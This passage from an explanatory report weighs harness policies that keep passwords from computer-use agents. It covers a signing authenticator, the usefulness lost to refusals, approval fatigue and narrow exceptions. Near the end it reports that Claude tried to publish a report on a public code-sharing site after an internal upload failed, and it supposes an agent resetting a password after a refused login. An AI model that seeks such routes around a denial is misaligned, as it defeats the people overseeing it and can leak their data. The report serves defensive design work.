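4. When the agent wants to do something, the harness tells the authenticator which service it is connected to. It takes this from the live connection, not from the model.
5. The authenticator checks the mandate and signs the request. For actions that the mandate marks as risky, it first asks the user to approve that exact action on her own device.
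6. The service checks the signature and the mandate, then gives the agent short-lived access.

Step 4 does the same job as a broker's address check. A deceived model can request a sign-in to an attacker's site, but the agent has no key for that site and no password to reveal, and a signature made for one web host won't work on another.

Unlike the broker and the imported session, the mandate limits what the agent can do after it has signed in. The invoice owner could let the agent download invoices until the end of the month and require her approval for any change to the account. An attacker who took control of the agent could still download invoices, but he couldn't change her email address without her approval.

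Ganesan hasn't built a full version of the authenticator or measured how it performs. He judges that the design would have blocked or contained each of five real incidents, but he describes these judgements as qualitative. In one of the incidents, from 2025, malicious versions of a programming tool called Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' computers. The authenticator would have left no readable keys on the disk to take.

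The design also has a weakness similar to that of the password managers. Secure hardware stops anybody from copying a key, but malicious software on the same computer can still send the authenticator requests to sign with it. The authenticator is supposed to sign only for programs it started. Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't prove which program made a request, so this check depends on ordinary software that an administrator could defeat. High-risk actions would still require the user's passkey, which protects her only if she reads what she is approving.

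The largest obstacle is that services have to accept such keys. Ganesan designed the system to fit existing standards, including OAuth, which lets a user give one program limited access to an account in another, but services have been slow to adopt even these standards. He cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source connectors between agents and other services, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

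The owner's web host may accept only a username and password. For such services, Ganesan suggests that the authenticator obtain access through a broker and keep the resulting token from the model. The agent would then again depend on a broker that can find the right field on the right page.

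## What refusal costs in usefulness

Suppose no broker supports the owner's web host, and she is away from her desk when the agent reaches the login form. If the harness refuses to type the password, the invoice waits until she comes back and spends a minute or two signing in. In other jobs, the same refusal makes the agent much less useful.

### Tasks that stop at a login

How long the agent waits for a person depends on the harness. Four of the five harnesses tested in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) wait for a response to an approval request with no time limit. If a handover at a login form works the same way, a task that the owner started before lunch could still be waiting when she returns.

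In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the company running the agent names a reviewer, and the run stops if the reviewer doesn't answer a request within a time limit. Microsoft warns that a reviewer who didn't start the run probably can't see what the agent has been doing, and so can't judge the request properly.

Nobody is there to take over during an overnight run, so one refusal can waste a whole night's work. Some products don't support unattended runs anyway. For example, Anthropic makes computer use in Claude Code available only in interactive sessions.

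An agent that refuses to type in password fields can't test a login screen for a developer. The test involves entering a correct password, a wrong one and perhaps none at all, and checking what the screen does each time. If the developer types the passwords, she is doing most of the testing herself.

Older desktop software is the hardest case. A stock-control program from 20 years ago may have no interface for other programs, and password managers may not recognise it. The company must then either have a person sign in or let the agent type the password.

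### People who can't easily type

Handing the keyboard back is a poor solution for people who find typing slow or painful and use an agent for that reason. Dictating the password isn't much better, since anyone in the room can hear it. A broker could help if the person can complete its approval step. A fingerprint reader may be as hard for them to use as a keyboard, so the broker should offer other methods, such as face recognition. The harness should also apply its rule against typing in password fields only to the agent's actions, because assistive tools enter text by similar means.

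The closest study, *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), gave eight blind people an agent that they could direct through a screen reader on their own Windows computers. Over three weeks, they gave it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications. The agent, running on GPT-5, fully carried out 52.5% of them.

Some participants chose not to give the agent tasks that involved banking, passwords or personal documents. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Refusing to type passwords would have made the agent only slightly less useful to these participants. But the study also included the command "Protect this document with a password", which an agent can't finish without filling in a password box.

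Screen readers are mostly operated from the keyboard, so many blind people can type a password themselves when the agent stops. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who can't type one, and they may be much more common among the users who depend most on an agent.

### How many tasks need a login

Nobody seems to have published how many of the tasks people give to agents need a login. Benchmarks can't provide this number, because their designers mostly left logins out.

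*WebHarbor* (2026), a collection of 153 working copies of real websites for training and testing agents, also surveys earlier benchmarks. None of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web requires a login, and only one of the 643 in WebVoyager tells the agent to sign in. WebArena and REAL have tasks inside accounts, but the agent starts already signed in. A harness that refused to type any password would therefore score almost the same on these four benchmarks, even if the refusals caused users' tasks to fail every day.

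Researchers also drop tasks because of account problems or checks that the visitor is human. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) leaves out eight Google Drive tasks from the desktop benchmark OSWorld because of problems with Google accounts and credentials. *PRO-CUA* (2026) leaves out WebVoyager's tasks on Google, GitHub and Allrecipes, where visitors had to prove they were human. *AgentHijack* (2026), which tests agents in faulty environments, includes a request for login verification but classifies it as an environment error.

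By contrast, GPT-4.1 classified 1,117 of WebHarbor's own 3,518 tasks (31.8%) as needing a login, and these tasks cover 135 of its 153 sites. The developers set out to include such tasks, so their share doesn't measure how often real users need them. But their spread across sites does show that most popular sites have something useful for an agent to do behind a login.

GPT-6 Astra completed 86.7% of WebHarbor's 306 test tasks when it operated the sites through their graphical interface and a script checked the results. Some of these tasks involve logging in, and their instructions usually include the username and password. If a developer makes the harness refuse to type in password fields, the agent will therefore score lower on WebHarbor, which gives no credit for keeping a password away from the model.

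### How often agents fail at the login itself

The best available measurement comes from WebHarbor, which tested four small models, each with about four billion parameters, on 226 WebArena tasks. The agent started signed in under one condition, and under the other it had to log in itself with a username and password given in the task description.

| Model | Starts signed in | Logs in itself |
|---|---|---|
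| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 17.3% | 15.5% |
| OpenWebRL-4B-SFT | 26.1% | 21.2% |
| OpenWebRL-4B (RL) | 20.4% | 16.8% |
| WebHarbor-4B | 28.8% | 26.1% |

Every model did worse overall when it had to log in, by 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points. These differences amount to only 4 to 11 tasks, so chance may explain part of them. On the GitLab tasks, WebHarbor-4B did better with login, at 30.4% instead of 25.0%.

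For these models, at least, keeping the password from the agent didn't make it less useful, as long as something else had signed it in. Refusing to type a password reduces an agent's usefulness when it has no other way to sign in.

Skyvern's *Web Bench* tested agents, including Skyvern's own, on live websites. It reports much lower success on tasks that involve logging in, entering second-factor codes, filling in forms or downloading files than on tasks that involve only reading. It doesn't give a separate success rate for logins, and the best agent overall ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken.

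Some sites turn agents away even when the password is correct. Skyvern lists login among its three largest infrastructure problems, citing Google's sign-in detecting a bot as an example. In WebHarbor's experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, none of which needed a login. Some tasks that stop at a password field would have failed even if the agent had typed the password, so they shouldn't all be counted as losses from refusing.

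Desktop software is already harder for agents than the web. In a June 2026 copy of its guidance on Copilot Studio, Microsoft gives success rates of about 80% on web tasks and 35% on desktop applications. But it published nearly the same figures in June 2025, so they probably don't describe current models. It also doesn't say how many of the desktop applications lacked accessibility labels. The figures suggest only that agents already fail often on old desktop software, and that a strict rule for unlabelled fields would add to those failures.

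### Five policies and four tasks

The next table compares five policies on four tasks. In the overnight job, the agent copies orders from a supplier's website into an old accounting program. The website and the program have separate logins.

The table assumes that:

- the invoice site, the supplier's site and the developer's test build label their password fields correctly, while the remote desktop and the accounting program provide no labels;
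- the field classifier recognises both unlabelled logins;
- nobody gives the agent a password that the policy won't let it type;
- the policy that refuses all unlabelled typing also refuses labelled password fields.

Each cell gives the outcome, who has to be there, and who receives the password. "Model" includes the model's provider.

| Policy | Invoice website | Records system by remote desktop | Login test with a dummy account | Overnight job |
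|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Finishes; nobody; model and web host | Finishes; nobody; model and hospital | Finishes; nobody; model and test build | Finishes; nobody; model, supplier and accounting program |
| Refuse labelled fields only | Finishes; owner; web host | Finishes; nobody; model and hospital | Developer has to type every password; developer; test build | Stops at the website; nobody is there; model has the accounting password |
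| Refuse labelled fields, classify the rest | Finishes; owner; web host | Finishes; receptionist, for the login and any false alarms; hospital | Developer has to type every password; developer; test build | Stops at the website; nobody is there; no one |
| Refuse all typing without a label | Finishes; owner; web host | Receptionist has to do the job herself; receptionist; hospital | Developer has to type every password; developer; test build | Stops at the website; nobody is there; no one |
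| Hand every login to a person or broker | Finishes; owner; web host and any broker | Finishes; receptionist; hospital | Finishes in part; developer, unless a broker signs in; test build and any broker | Finishes if a broker supports both logins; nobody; broker, supplier and accounting program |

Refusing only labelled fields gives the worst result in the overnight job. The company gives the agent the accounting password because the policy allows the agent to type it there. The agent then stops at the supplier's website, so the company has exposed a password and still has no orders in its accounts.

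Adding a classifier protects the passwords for the records system and the accounting program. Refusing all unlabelled typing stops the receptionist's job. It protects no further passwords in this table, but only because the classifier is assumed to work. If the classifier missed the records system's login screen, the stricter policy would still keep the agent from typing there.

Handing over every login doesn't depend on the classifier, because the agent has no password to give away if the harness misses a field.

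This policy is harder to apply to a login test, because a broker can enter the correct password but won't normally enter a wrong one to see whether the error message appears. The overnight job needs a broker that can fill in a login without a person's approval. Copilot Studio can do this with stored credentials, but Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, reports that its password entry works only on websites and in programs built with Windows' native frameworks. That excludes Electron and Java programs, games and anything that runs through Citrix. If the blog is right, this alternative is unavailable for many of the programs that lack useful labels.

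### Questions that people stop reading

A harness could complete many of these tasks by asking for permission instead of refusing, but people often approve requests without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary commands that testers were asked to approve. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had answered 50 or more requests.

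With the invented costs used earlier for an ordinary account, asking the user is worse than blocking once the user wrongly approves about 7% of the flagged password boxes. The testers wrongly approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands.

People would probably do better with logins than the testers did with dangerous commands. A login form is easier to recognise, and the testers knew they were in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the result to promote an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

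Anthropic reports that in everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different one, not because they see a danger. Still, the difference suggests that people do read some requests, particularly when the answer affects work they care about.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated sessions of ten tasks in which each request made the user more likely to approve the next one. Asking less often helped only if the remaining questions covered the actions that mattered, which is a reason to ask about logins but not about every unlabelled box. The researchers chose the strength of this fatigue effect themselves, so developers can't use the simulation to work out how many questions are too many.

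*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends starting the question with the harness's own warning and putting the model's explanation after it, because the explanation can sound calm even when the action is dangerous. At a login form, the first line could read "This box appears to take a password".

A harness shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as evidence that it can stop asking for them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work, without trusting the agent any more than before.

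### Switching the safeguard off

A user who is tired of interruptions may turn the checks off, which removes protection on every site. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval. The researchers conclude that frequent, uninformative questions drive people to approve everything. The reports don't show how often this happens, because people rarely report a session in which nothing went wrong. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* makes a similar claim about harmless requests, but presents it as a belief based on a single observation.

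*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that users' only alternative to approving actions themselves was often an automatic reviewer, which they may have little or no control over.

None of this evidence is specifically about password fields. The nearest example is an anecdote from before computer-use agents were common. In *SoundFlow Cannot Interact w/ SecurityAgent*, Miller (2023) complained that the Mac automation program SoundFlow wouldn't type his password into a macOS security prompt. He had used a script to save time when installing many updates. SoundFlow's support staff told him that macOS blocked this on purpose and advised him not to store passwords in scripts. Miller replied that he had taken precautions, mentioned a rival program that seemed able to do it, and asked again how to get around the block.

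Users may also paste their passwords into the chat, hoping the agent will continue. 1Password, which sells an alternative, has said that people give agents their passwords, but there seem to be no published figures on how often this happens or whether refusals make it more common. If a user does paste her password after a refusal, the model and its provider receive it, and the harness still won't type it. The refusal message should therefore tell her not to send the password and give her a button to take over the browser.

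The agent may also look for another way in. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to try alternatives when a user denies permission. Anthropic reports that in its own work, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked the attempt. After a refusal at a login form, an agent with access to the owner's email might similarly try to reset her password. This is conjecture, but it would be sensible for the harness to pause the whole task after a refused login until somebody responds.

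### Exceptions

Exceptions can recover some of the lost work without removing the rule everywhere.

The safest exception allows only a fixed dummy password in a named test build. The instructions for building WebHarbor's sites, for example, give four standard test users one shared password. An attacker who deceived the model could get, at most, a password that opens nothing of value through this exception. The exception becomes dangerous if the test system contains a copy of real customer data, or if somebody uses the same password on a live server.

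An exception for a named application is riskier, because the password is real. In the overnight job, the company could let the agent type one stored password into the accounting program, for an account that can enter orders but not make payments. The harness should identify the program by its publisher and signature, if the program has them. A remote-desktop viewer is a poor choice for such an exception, because permission to type in the viewer could cover every computer the user reaches through it.

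In a company, an administrator can make these decisions in advance instead of leaving them to an employee who wants to finish a task. Microsoft recommends restricted environments, accounts with as few privileges as possible, and lists of permitted sites and applications. It warns against relying on an agent's requests for human help to enforce rules, since the model may not trigger one when it should. Microsoft says that when these lists are used in Copilot Studio, a run stops if the agent goes outside them. But an administrator's mistake affects every employee the policy covers, and a policy that is too strict may push employees towards tools the company doesn't control.

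Exceptions also tend to become too broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic says many of these rules let the agent run any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. In auto mode, Claude Code now ignores rules this broad.

A harness could likewise reject any password exception that covers a whole browser, require each exception to name a site or application and a specific account, and delete the exception when the test or contract it was written for ends.
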